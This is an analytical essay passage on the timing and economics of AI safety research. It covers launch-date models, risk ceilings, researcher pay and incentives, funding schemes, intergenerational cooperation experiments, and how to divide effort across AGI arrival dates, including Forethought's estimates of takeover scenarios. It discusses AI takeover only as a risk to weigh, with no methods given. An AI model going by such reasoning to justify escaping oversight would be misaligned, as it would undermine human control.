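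Häggström's third objection is that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be too strict, because it would amount to a ban, but he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the risks can help her without taking the decision away.

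The world's eight billion people must all have the same AI launch date, even though an 80-year-old may want to hurry and a 20-year-old may want to wait. An early launch imposes a risk of death on people who did not agree to it, and so does a long delay. A majority can end a delay if it changes its mind, although too late for anyone who has died by then, whereas nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone.

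### What a month of delay buys

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) models when to launch superintelligence from the standpoint of humanity as a whole. As Bostrom summarises it, humanity faces a background risk each year it waits and a single additional risk when it launches. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. The model does not count ordinary deaths against waiting, because other people are born.

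If the background risk of extinction is 0.2 percent a year and the risk from AI is 50 percent today but falls by 10 percent a year, the chance of a safe launch grows by more than 0.2 percent a year for about 30 years. Bostrom's formula gives 9.4 years mainly because it replaces the 0.2 percent with an average person's 2.5 percent annual risk of death. But a 30-year-old's death rate is also very low at first, so her best delay was over 20 years. A young researcher can therefore have a selfish reason to wait nearly as long as someone concerned for all future generations would.

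Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, also accounts for the danger that AI poses before any final launch. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (November 2026), he separates the danger of having a model in use, which grows with every month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger model, which depends on the size of the advance. Slowing down prolongs the first danger and does not by itself reduce the second, so it helps only if researchers use the time to make later models safer.

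Suppose that models now in use have a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and that all later advances together carry a 20 percent risk. Delaying those advances for a month of safety research then adds half a percentage point of risk. The delay makes people safer if the research cuts the 20 percent by a twentieth, which removes one point, but less safe if the research cuts it by only a hundredth, which removes 0.2 points.

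Gan uses this distinction to examine proposals by the AI Futures Project. One would limit each leading AI company to about a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. Another would stop companies from improving their most capable models and have them use all their computing power to serve customers. In Gan's terms, the second proposal adds months of danger but leaves no computing power for safety research, unless companies change how they use the time.

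A country that slows down too much could also lose its lead. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. He therefore asks whether a company could keep its monthly risk below a limit and still reach each stage of progress no more than 12 months late.

In his example, AI would normally take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. The final model's risk would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Using all the company's computing power, that would take at least 17.2 months, and the deadline allows 30 months in total. The company could keep both promises only if safety research were at least 57 percent as productive as the example assumes.

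Gan suggests devoting all computing power to safety first and then repeating the original development path. This is possible because computing power quadruples each year, so a company that starts a year late can do the same research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, which frees many of the rest for safety. Even if safety research is barely productive enough for this plan, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

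The numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk. His plan is also the reverse of Bostrom's, which is to hurry to AGI and do much of the safety work afterwards. Which plan is better depends on how much of what researchers learn from today's models will apply to later ones, and on whether the last steps to AGI are themselves dangerous.

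### The slowdown Amodei wants

Häggström worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to move even faster. In September 2026 Amodei instead called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan, he argued that slowing AI's gains in capability could allow an extra year or two for work on alignment, testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

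About 124 million people, or 1.6 percent of the population, would die of all causes during a two-year delay. If superintelligence could have saved all of them, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by roughly 1.6 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. If the risk is 10 percent today and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the delay would lower the risk by 1.9 points and save an expected 150 million lives, which is a narrow gain. If safety work removed only 5 percent each year, the delay would no longer be worthwhile. With a 20 percent risk today and 10 percent removed each year, the reduction would be 3.8 points.

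Even Bostrom's original formula, which overstates the harm of waiting, gives little reason to oppose a delay of this length. At a 20 percent risk, the best delay under the formula is eight months, but waiting two years instead would lower people's life expectancy by only 0.3 percent. Bostrom might still prefer to delay for those two years after AGI exists rather than before. But according to Gan, Amodei argues that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

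A two-year delay would probably require rivals to slow down too, since the AI Futures Project estimates that they would catch up in about a year. The delay would hardly change which researchers live to see superintelligence, because a 30-year-old has about a 0.3 percent chance of dying in the next two years, and a 60-year-old about a 2 percent chance.

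## What researchers gain before the payoff

When people choose a career, they usually consider what they will personally get out of it. A researcher who helps superintelligence arrive safely in 30 years will share the benefit with everyone alive then, so she will receive only a tiny part of it. The chance that she dies first reduces her share only slightly.

### Four factors in a private return

Her private return from a distant benefit is

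R = B × p × S × D × s

B is the value of the benefit to the whole world, and p is the chance that her work determines whether the world gets it. S is the chance that she is alive to enjoy it, D is the discount for delay, and s is her share of the benefit.

A researcher who is 35 now has about an 86 percent chance of being alive in 2056. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a benefit that year counts for 41 percent of the same benefit today. Suppose it is worth $10 million to each of eight billion people, the round figure for a statistical life, and her work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference. The world's total is then $80 quadrillion, her share is one eight-billionth, and her return is

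$80 quadrillion × 1/100,000 × 0.86 × 0.41 × 1/8,000,000,000 = $35

Changing the factors shows which of them keep the return so low:

| Change | Her return |
| --- | --- |
| None | $35 |
| She is certain to be alive | $41 |
| She does not discount for delay | $86 |
| She is certain to be alive and does not discount | $100 |
| Her work is ten times as likely to make the difference | $350 |
| She receives a millionth of the benefit | $280,000 |

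Immortality would be worth $6 to her. Mortality matters more to an older researcher, since someone who is 60 has only about a 28 percent chance of being alive in 2056, which cuts the return to $12. But nobody of any age would choose a career for $35 or for $100. The return is small mainly because the benefit goes to everyone and one person's work is unlikely to decide whether it comes, rather than because the researcher may die first.

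### One researcher's effect on everyone else

A 2023 version of the collective action argument assumes that a researcher has a 5 percent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points, and that she values her own life at $6.5 million. Her work is then worth 0.05 × 0.05 × $6.5 million, or $16,250, to her. Spending five years on a graduate stipend of $35,000 a year instead of a junior software engineer's salary of $123,000 a year would cost her $440,000.

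Caring about other people narrows the gap. If she also values the life of each of 150 people she knows at a tenth of her own, that adds $243,750, which is still too little. If she values all eight billion lives as highly as her own, her work is worth $400 trillion, more than three times what the world economy produces in a year.

That last figure is much too high. It uses $20 million per life, a value already raised to allow for people's concern for others, so it counts some of that concern twice. A bigger problem is that it assumes too large an effect for one person. The example starts from a 20 percent risk of extinction, which 80 researchers would eliminate if each removed a quarter of a percentage point, but about 600 people already work full-time on technical AI safety.

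Other estimates are far lower. The middle case in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives the whole field a 50 percent chance of cutting the risk by 5 percentage points. Divided among 2,500 researchers, that is 1 in 100,000 each, the figure used above. But this is an average, and an extra researcher probably adds less. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* pointed out that 500 people would be much more than half as likely to avert disaster as 1,000 people.

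*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* allows for this by assuming that each doubling of all the research done so far removes a twentieth of the risk. The author, a first-year university student, has since warned that one of the main inputs was wrong and others may be, but the method works with any numbers. If the risk is 10 percent and the field's total is 15,000 person-years, a new researcher who adds ten contributes about a thousandth of a doubling, which lowers the risk by about 1 in 200,000. If there is a 70 percent chance that someone equally good would otherwise have taken the job, her own effect falls to about 1 in 700,000.

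Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what money achieves implies an even smaller effect, about 1 in eight million for a 40-year career. With $10 million per life and no discount for delay or death, the results are:

| Effect of one researcher on the risk | Value to her | Value of 150 people she knows, at a tenth each | Value to everyone alive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 400 (the 2023 version) | $25,000 | $375,000 | $200 trillion |
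| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $1,500 | $800 billion |
| 1 in 700,000 | $14 | $210 | $114 billion |
| 1 in 8 million | $1.25 | $19 | $10 billion |

The $400 trillion figure was wrong, but correcting it strengthens the collective action argument. Even in the last row, the world gains about 800 times what the career costs. But the researcher and the people she knows gain almost nothing, so ordinary concern for friends and family can't make up for her lost income.

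Many people apply to work on AI safety, though hardly anyone would if they chose jobs on this basis alone. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. The student's post gives slower growth of 1.8 times a year, or about sixfold over three years, but the number of working researchers grows only 1.25 times a year. Many applicants presumably care about strangers more than the argument assumes, and the work also brings them benefits they do not have to wait 30 years for.

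### Pay and equity

METR (2026) advertises research jobs in Berkeley at $285,548 to $503,116 a year, and may pay exceptional people much more. Someone who earns the lowest of these salaries and works 2,000 hours a year makes $35 in about 15 minutes. The pay comparison in the 2023 argument is out of date for the best-funded nonprofits, since METR's lowest advertised salary is above the $250,000 used in that comparison for work on making AI more capable.

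AI companies pay more. Anthropic advertised a job as Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, at $315,000 to $340,000 a year plus equity. By March 2026 it was offering $350,000 to $500,000 for the same job.

Equity can be worth far more than salary. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock-based pay in 2025, as Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The equivalent average at Google before it went public was about $250,000 in today's money. OpenAI's average covers all staff, so safety researchers may receive more or less.

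A researcher can therefore work on alignment at an AI company without giving up industry pay. Researchers now sacrifice income mostly when they work elsewhere. METR describes its pay as competitive with local technology jobs "excluding equity", so someone who could have received OpenAI's average equity compensation would give up $1.5 million a year by working there.

Universities pay far less than either. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* puts postdoctoral researchers at around $50,000 a year and the most sought-after company researchers at over $30 million. A postdoc who turned down METR's lowest salary for five years would lose nearly $1.2 million. People in the field say experimental work generally offers better pay and more secure jobs than theory. Researchers who choose long-horizon theory therefore often give up the most money.

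Equity also affects what people want to happen soon. A stake in an AI company gains value if the company grows, and growth depends partly on releasing more capable models. A safety researcher who finds a reason to delay a release may lower the value of her own shares. She may report the problem anyway, but she faces a conflict of interest that a colleague whose work helps the model ship on time does not.

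### Credit for work nobody can check yet

Recognition also comes long before 2056. But nobody can test an alignment method on a superintelligence that does not exist, so colleagues have to reward work that looks useful. A researcher can build a good reputation on a method that later fails or makes things worse. A commenter on the student's post thought the hard part of an AI safety career was making sure its effect is positive, because people who exaggerate their results encourage false hope.

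Fast online publication suits a striking experiment much better than a theory that takes ten years to develop. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Researchers therefore post papers online before peer review or write them up on LessWrong. Adam Gleave, the founder of another safety nonprofit, FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter already, and there is less reason to submit to a conference if a researcher's standing depends on likes.

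At AI companies, researchers may also need permission to publish. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff looked for unflattering implications. He said that most comments from outside the research team concerned the company's image, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to pass review. This is one anonymous account, but the incentive makes sense, because a researcher who can't publish a result gets no outside credit for it.

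Short timelines discourage people from writing papers. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AGI within two years might feel there is no time for "standing around writing". Two months spent writing up a paper is 8 percent of the time left if AGI arrives in 2028, but less than 1 percent if it arrives in 2050.

Not publishing is reasonable for a researcher who correctly expects AGI soon. If AGI comes later, however, other people will have to continue the work, and they can't build on what she never wrote down. Papers are the main way her results can outlast her, so her death would set the research back more if she skipped them. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, found that safety researchers outside universities also gave other reasons for not publishing: they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write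 machine learning papers, or were too busy.

### Grants and friends

Most safety groups outside AI companies depend on a fairly small number of donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. A researcher on a two-year grant, like the one Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research, has to show some results before the money runs out.

Suppose a 35-year-old researcher who lives on two-year grants starts one of Soares's 25-year pieces of serial work. She needs 13 grants, which means 12 renewals. If each renewal has a 90 percent chance of success, she has a 28 percent chance of getting all of them, compared with about a 90 percent chance of being alive at the end. She is far more likely to lose her funding than to die before she finishes, so a sensible person in her position would pick a shorter project.

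Researchers can also enjoy friendship and a shared purpose from their first week, no matter when superintelligence arrives, though these are harder to value in money. METR advertises a "tight-knit, collaborative research culture" and describes itself as driven by its mission. Transformer reports that safety researchers around San Francisco often have close friends, colleagues and partners at the same organisations, and that some live only with others in the same circle.

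One drawback of belonging to a research community is the pull towards whatever the group currently admires. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, recently became very popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and some grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a less flattering explanation in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

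A close community can also support work with no early results. Few employers would pay someone to think about the theory of machine goals for ten years, but friends who consider the question important may keep that person going. Belonging to a community can shorten or lengthen researchers' time horizons, depending on which community they join.

### Saving for retirement

Someone who expects superintelligence within ten years may see little point in a pension, since they won't need the money if AI kills everyone or makes everyone rich. It is unclear how many safety researchers act on this reasoning, but any who skip a pension and turn out to be wrong will have less money in retirement.

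A 35-year-old who saves $20,000 a year at 5 percent interest has about $1.3 million at 65. If she waits ten years before starting, she has about $660,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecast, the chance of AGI by the year she turns 65 is slightly under half. Waiting would cost her about half her retirement savings, and even if AGI has arrived by then, it may not have made her rich.

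Fore reports that Dario Amodei has suggested companies might one day keep paying human employees long after they stop being economically useful. Amodei presents this as a long-term possibility in a very rich world, and it is not a reliable basis for retirement planning.

Savings also affect which research people can do. A researcher who has saved two years' expenses can leave a company after a disagreement, or work on an unfashionable idea until a funder notices it. One who has saved nothing because she expects AGI soon has to choose work that somebody will pay for now.

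### Experiments on leaving something for the next group

None of these rewards explains why people would accept a loss to benefit future strangers. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people will.

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) put people into groups of five, called generations. The first group had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80 percent chance that another would follow. Nobody in a later group could reward or punish an earlier one, so a selfish player would take all 20 units.

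Sixty-eight percent of the players took no more than their fair share of ten units. But of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only four still had a full pool. Two had one for the third group, and no fourth group received anything. One greedy player is usually enough to empty the pool, since four people taking ten units and one taking 20 use 60 between them, ten more than their combined fair share. If each player has a 68 percent chance of taking a fair share or less, all five will do so only about 15 percent of the time.

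When groups voted instead, with each player proposing an amount and everyone receiving the median proposal, all 20 pools lasted until their games ended. Voting lets three considerate players overrule two greedy ones, which would save the pool about 81 percent of the time even if nobody behaved differently. But players also became more generous, and 88 percent proposed a fair share or less. At that rate, a majority saves the pool about 99 percent of the time. Hauser and colleagues think some people had taken more only because they expected others to empty the pool anyway.

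To protect the pool, the vote had to bind all five players. In another version of the experiment, three players had to follow the median of their own votes, while the other two could take whatever they liked. In simulations based on the players' real decisions, 1.5 percent of pools survived 15 generations under this rule, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound everyone. In a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, the experimenters left open whether voting had changed people's motives or only given confidence to those who already felt responsible.

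*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the experiment with 415 people recruited online. Some knew that the pool would refill if the group took no more than 40 units, while others knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50. AI safety has the same uncertainty, because nobody knows how much research is enough. Voting again sustained the pools, whether or not the limit was known, while groups that did not vote often emptied theirs. The replication is useful but not fully independent, since Hauser took part in both studies.

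The experiments are evidence against the claim that people do not work for benefits they will not see, but they tested only small sacrifices. In the 2023 version, a player who took a fair share kept 40 cents instead of the maximum $1, a far smaller sacrifice than giving up $1.5 million a year. The next group also played soon afterwards, and nobody had to think about dying.

Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, a psychologist at Duke University, and her colleagues found that people who had just read about death became more generous towards future people. The psychologists attribute this to a wish to leave something behind. If they are right, a researcher who knows she will not live to see a result might care about it more. The evidence is weak, because other psychologists have had trouble reproducing the results of some of the best-known experiments with reminders of death.

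### Paying people before the benefit arrives

Funders can't give a researcher a larger share of a benefit that goes to everyone, but they can pay her long before it arrives, as a salary already does. The harder problem is paying for slow work without rewarding people for doing nothing.

One way is to pay by milestones. The researcher and the funder agree on a result that an outside reviewer can check in two or three years, and after the review the funder pays for the next stage. If the researcher dies after seven stages of a ten-stage project, she has been paid for those seven, and her successor has a record to start from. This works well for problems that come with a score, like the ones Chen and colleagues gave their agents, but badly for a search for new concepts, where nobody can say in advance what the third stage should produce. Researchers on such projects would end up inventing milestones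 they knew they could reach.

A prize pays only for the final result, so the funder does not need to know how to reach it. But the researcher carries all the risk. If she has a 2 percent chance of winning $1 million in ten years, the prize is worth about $15,000 to her now. To match ten years of pay at $300,000 a year, it would have to be about $175 million. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to P versus NP since 2000, and nobody has claimed it. Grigori Perelman, the only person to solve one of the institute's seven prize problems, turned the money down. Prizes can draw attention to a question, but they rarely support people while they work on it. They also require someone who can recognise a correct answer.

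Longer grants reduce the number of renewals a project needs. With five-year grants, the 25-year project needs four renewals instead of 12, and the chance of getting them all rises from 28 to 66 percent. However, the funder loses the option to stop early. Suppose 100 people receive $300,000 a year for five years, and after two years half of them are clearly getting nowhere. The last three years of those 50 grants cost $45 million of the $150 million total. A reasonable compromise is a rolling grant, which the funder reviews every year but always gives three years' notice before ending.

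An endowment can keep funding a research post after its first holder dies or retires. At a return of 3 percent after inflation, $10 million pays $300,000 a year indefinitely. Endowing posts for all 600 of today's technical safety researchers would cost $6 billion. Fore reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders, each worth over $3.7 billion, have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. That comes to about $21 billion, more than enough to endow the posts, though they have not promised it to AI safety. But the same $10 million could pay for 33 person-years of work straight away, while an endowed post will have supplied only seven if AGI arrives in 2033.

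Under retrospective funding, a foundation promises to pay later for work that has proved useful. Suppose it promises $2 million in 2036 for a detection method that AI companies have adopted by then. A researcher working on such a method sells her claim to the payment to an investor today. If the investor thinks she has a 20 percent chance of success and wants a return of 8 percent a year, the claim is worth about $185,000. She gets the money now, and if the method succeeds, the investor can collect in 2036 whether or not she is alive.

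The foundation must still exist in 2036, keep its promise and be able to tell which work was useful. It can see whether companies have adopted a method, but not whether the method prevented a catastrophe. The arrangement can also encourage gambling, because an investor who backs a project that turns out to be dangerous loses only the purchase price, however much harm it does, but receives the full reward if the project succeeds by luck. A foundation could reduce this problem by refusing to pay for work that looked reckless when it began, even if it turned out well.

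## How effort is divided between early and late benefits

A funder who has found a way to pay for slow research still has to decide how much of it to fund. Money spent on a 25-year search for new concepts can't also pay for tests of next year's models, and nobody knows how soon people will need either.

### Probability times the difference that work makes

One way to choose which AI arrival date to prepare for is to multiply each date's probability by the amount of risk that extra work would remove if AI arrived then. The next researcher would then prepare for the date with the highest product.

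Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives this rule a simple form. He assumes that nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is, so each doubling of the work on it adds about the same amount to the chance of success. The value of a little extra work on one case is then proportional to

p × n / r

Here p is the probability of the case, r is the total work people will do on it before AI arrives, and n is the usefulness of work done today relative to work done just before the deadline.

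Suppose AI will arrive in 3, 10 or 30 years, each case needs different research, and n is the same for all of them. A foundation can pay for 400 researcher-years. Other people will do a certain amount of work whatever the foundation does, and they have the most time for it in the 30-year case. The best division is:

| AI arrives in | Probability | Researcher-years from others | Researcher-years from the foundation | Total |
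| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 20% | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| 10 years | 30% | 130 | 170 | 300 |
| 30 years | 50% | 450 | 50 | 500 |

The foundation's first researcher-year is worth nine times as much in the three-year case as in the 30-year case (0.20/20 against 0.50/450). That advantage shrinks as the foundation hires more people for the three-year case. The foundation should stop shifting money between cases when another researcher-year would be worth the same in all three, which happens when the total work in each case is proportional to its probability. The 30-year case, which is the most likely, then has the most total work but receives the least from the foundation.

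The foundation's best split depends on how other people divide their effort. If that division were reversed, with 450 on the three-year case and 20 on the 30-year case, the foundation should put nothing into the three-year case and about 324 researcher-years into the 30-year case.

The rule does not depend on when a researcher will die unless she counts only benefits to herself, in which case nearly all her effort should go to the early dates.

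### Ord's reasons for working early and late

A funder can use the rule to decide which dates to prepare for, but some kinds of work are better done early whatever the date. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, first gives a reason to wait, which is that people see distant dangers poorly. He calls this nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done decades ahead has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

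His reasons for starting early mostly concern work that makes later work better. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner helps more. Training is also worth more early in a career, when the person has longer to use it. Money earned early can be invested to pay for more work later, as Hanson also noted, and recruiting can grow faster still, since some recruits bring in others. He suggests that an early hour of recruiting could lead to a hundred extra hours of work, and that early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as other work.

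He also gives serial time as a reason, but is less sure of it than of the others. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, far shorter than the 25-year pieces of work that Soares imagines.

But growth takes time. If each newcomer brought in others at the field's recent growth rate of 21 percent a year, one extra person today would become 1.8 people after three years, 6.7 after ten and about 300 after 30. Reaching Ord's factor of ten would take 12 years. These estimates are too high, since some of those people would have joined anyway and no field can grow at 21 percent forever.

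When Ord wrote, surveyed experts put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. He recommended more work on direction, skills and growth over the next decade, followed by more research on specific risks. That decade ended in 2024, and his own median estimate for transformative AI is now 2038, so his reasoning now supports research on specific risks much more strongly than it did then.

He always allowed some direct research early on. It can show whether a danger is real, persuade other academics to take the subject seriously, and give donors and recruits a shared focus. Much of the work on model organisms does at least one of these things.

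People can also respond to nearsightedness by working on nearer dangers instead of postponing their work. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives nearsightedness as a reason to favour near-term risks, and so does Cotton-Barratt. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare two scenarios, one in which AI arrives within 20 years and one in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years.

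Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem, and that the late problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one. Cotton-Barratt then assumed instead that work done today attracts more work in proportion. Under that assumption, the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received, and the late problem had received about three times as much. This gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the late problem about 1.5 times as valuable.

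He expected the true figure to lie between the two results, but his colleagues disagreed so much about relevance and future resources that the first calculation could give anything from 0.15 to 20. On the Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecast, AGI within 20 years is now about 0.7 times as likely as AGI in the 50 years after that. If the other medians stayed the same, the two calculations would give about 11 and 2.2, and both would favour preparing for early arrival.

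### What a takeover would cost in 2027, 2035 or 2045

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from Forethought, questions the usual preference for early dates. Forethought is a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI could go well. The note compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research without people: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It compares them only on "leverage", the good someone could do if a given date turned out to be right, and leaves aside how likely each date is.

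In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies probably develops advanced AI first, AI then improves very quickly, and safety groups have more money than they can spend in time. By 2035, governments will have years of practice with AI, but some of today's leading companies may have fallen behind, and China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The safety field will have had two more decades to learn and save, though it may find fewer good uses for its money.

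People who focus on AI arriving early argue that few others are preparing for that possibility and that AI is more likely to take over if it arrives soon. Forethought accepts both points but adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. On this view, the value of the work is the risk it removes multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover.

Two authors, identified as Mia and Will, estimated that second factor as the chance that four further things go right. Mia's figure comes first in each cell:

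| Assuming AI does not take over, the chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No group of fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or pandemic | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people in power having good values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| No later failure to reflect or to bargain well | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
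| All four | 21%, 4.4% | 27%, 6.8% | 16%, 4.3% |

(Forethought prints 0.14 for Mia's 2045 result, but her four figures multiply to 0.16.)

Mia and Will both rate 2035 highest. A future without a takeover is worth more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, by 29 percent on Mia's figures and 54 percent on Will's. Work to prevent a takeover therefore does more good in the 2027 case only if it removes at least that much more risk there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. It advises funders to aim closer to 2035, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, and because funders might later be able to hire large numbers of AI workers.

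For people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on scenarios where AI arrives in 2045. Their work would be wasted if AI took over, which Forethought considers less likely if AI arrives late.

The choice also depends on how likely each case is. On Will's figures, a researcher who could remove twice as much risk in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case has 1.3 times as much leverage in the 2027 case. She should still prepare for 2035 unless 2027 is at least 77 percent as likely as 2035. The end of 2027 is little more than a year away, and even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts are among the earliest, gave only about a 10 percent chance that AI would match top experts at virtually every cognitive task by 2027.

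Forethought admits that the estimates are fragile. Mia calls several of hers "illegible guesses", and both authors say 2027 could have come out on top if they had made the estimates on another day. They first expected later dates to look best, and changed their minds mainly because China is more likely to lead if AI arrives late. A reader who expects less harm from a Chinese lead than they do would rate 2045 higher.

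Some researchers also object that work aimed at early arrival is still useful if AI arrives late, but work aimed at late arrival is seldom ready if AI arrives early. Forethought partly agrees, because people working on urgent problems today form a research community that can later turn to other problems. If the objection is right, treating the two cases separately, as the foundation in the example did, undervalues preparing for early arrival.

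### Projects that need five years or more

In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of arrival dates for transformative AI instead of choosing one. He gives an 80 percent chance that it will arrive between three and 100 years from now. He wants governments to prepare more for early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may be planning too much around it.

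His own example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of coming sooner, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. It would be worth writing if, before this reduction, it were at least 1.25 times as valuable as a project that had an immediate effect.

Kokotajlo's dates are less favourable to slow projects. As Ord reports them, they imply a 28 percent chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term and 35 percent during the next. A project that pays off only in January 2033 would keep 37 percent of its value, so it would need to be 2.7 times as good as an immediate one to be equally worth doing. Ord thinks differences of that size are common. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after they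 allow for the chance that transformative AI arrives early.

On Ord's forecast, a 30-year-old author is about 20 times as likely to see transformative AI arrive within five years as to die in that time.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview, lists choosing the plan that minimises regret, rather than the one that does the most good, among the mistakes people make when they don't know when AGI will arrive. A researcher might bitterly regret writing a book if AGI arrived just before it was published, but writing it could still have been the best plan given what she knew.

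### If nothing can work soon

*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*, a short post on LessWrong, considers someone who believes that AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon and that no available approach can make that less likely. It argues that she should work on longer projects, such as foundational research or building up the field, although she will probably not live to finish them, because they would help in the unlikely case that there is time and she already believes that near-term work is useless.

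This follows from the allocation rule. If extra work removes no risk in the early case, the product for that case is zero no matter how probable the case is, so any benefit in the late case is larger.

The conclusion is very sensitive to that zero. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that AI arrives within five years and a 10 percent chance that it takes 20. If long-horizon work would remove one percentage point of risk in the 20-year case, its expected benefit is 0.1 points. Suppose a near-term project would also remove one point, but only in the five-year case and only if its approach works. The near-term project is the better choice if its approach has more than about an 11 percent chance of working, because 0.9 × 0.11 is about 0.1.

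That much confidence is hard to justify. A commenter on the post pointed out that people have hardly tried most near-term approaches, so it would be wrong to say these approaches have failed. Chen and colleagues' agents have since reduced ten kinds of fault in small models, which shows that near-term methods can have some effect, but not that they would stop a superintelligence. The post's author also does not rule out near-term success, and supports funding a mixture of projects.

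The argument also omits a benefit of long-horizon research. If Nesov is right that AI systems could continue unfinished work, such research has some value even if AI arrives early. A researcher can agree with him without believing that near-term work is hopeless.

### Whether distant dangers distract from present harms

So far this section has compared different dates for the same kind of danger. Critics of the whole field say that focusing on extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming, for instance through biased decisions, false information and loss of privacy.

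A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects similar statements from the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, and from Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta. Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who have invested in AI companies. Clegg's similar position complicates that charge, since he was speaking for a large AI developer himself.

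A UK House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article also reports a complaint from the global South that people in rich countries decide which dangers matter most, while misinformation has already done damage in countries such as Kenya.

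Swoboda and colleagues set out the steps by which talk of existential risk is alleged to draw attention away from present harms. Such talk is supposed to attract investment, let technology executives dominate policy, turn public discussion towards the future and lead politicians to make laws for AI that does not exist yet.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for most of this. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than talk of extinction does. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what the critics would predict. But they accept that some conflicts are real. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data may help people now but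 do nothing to prevent extinction.

Their examples are inconclusive, because nobody knows what Newsom would have signed if no one had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

### The headline experiments

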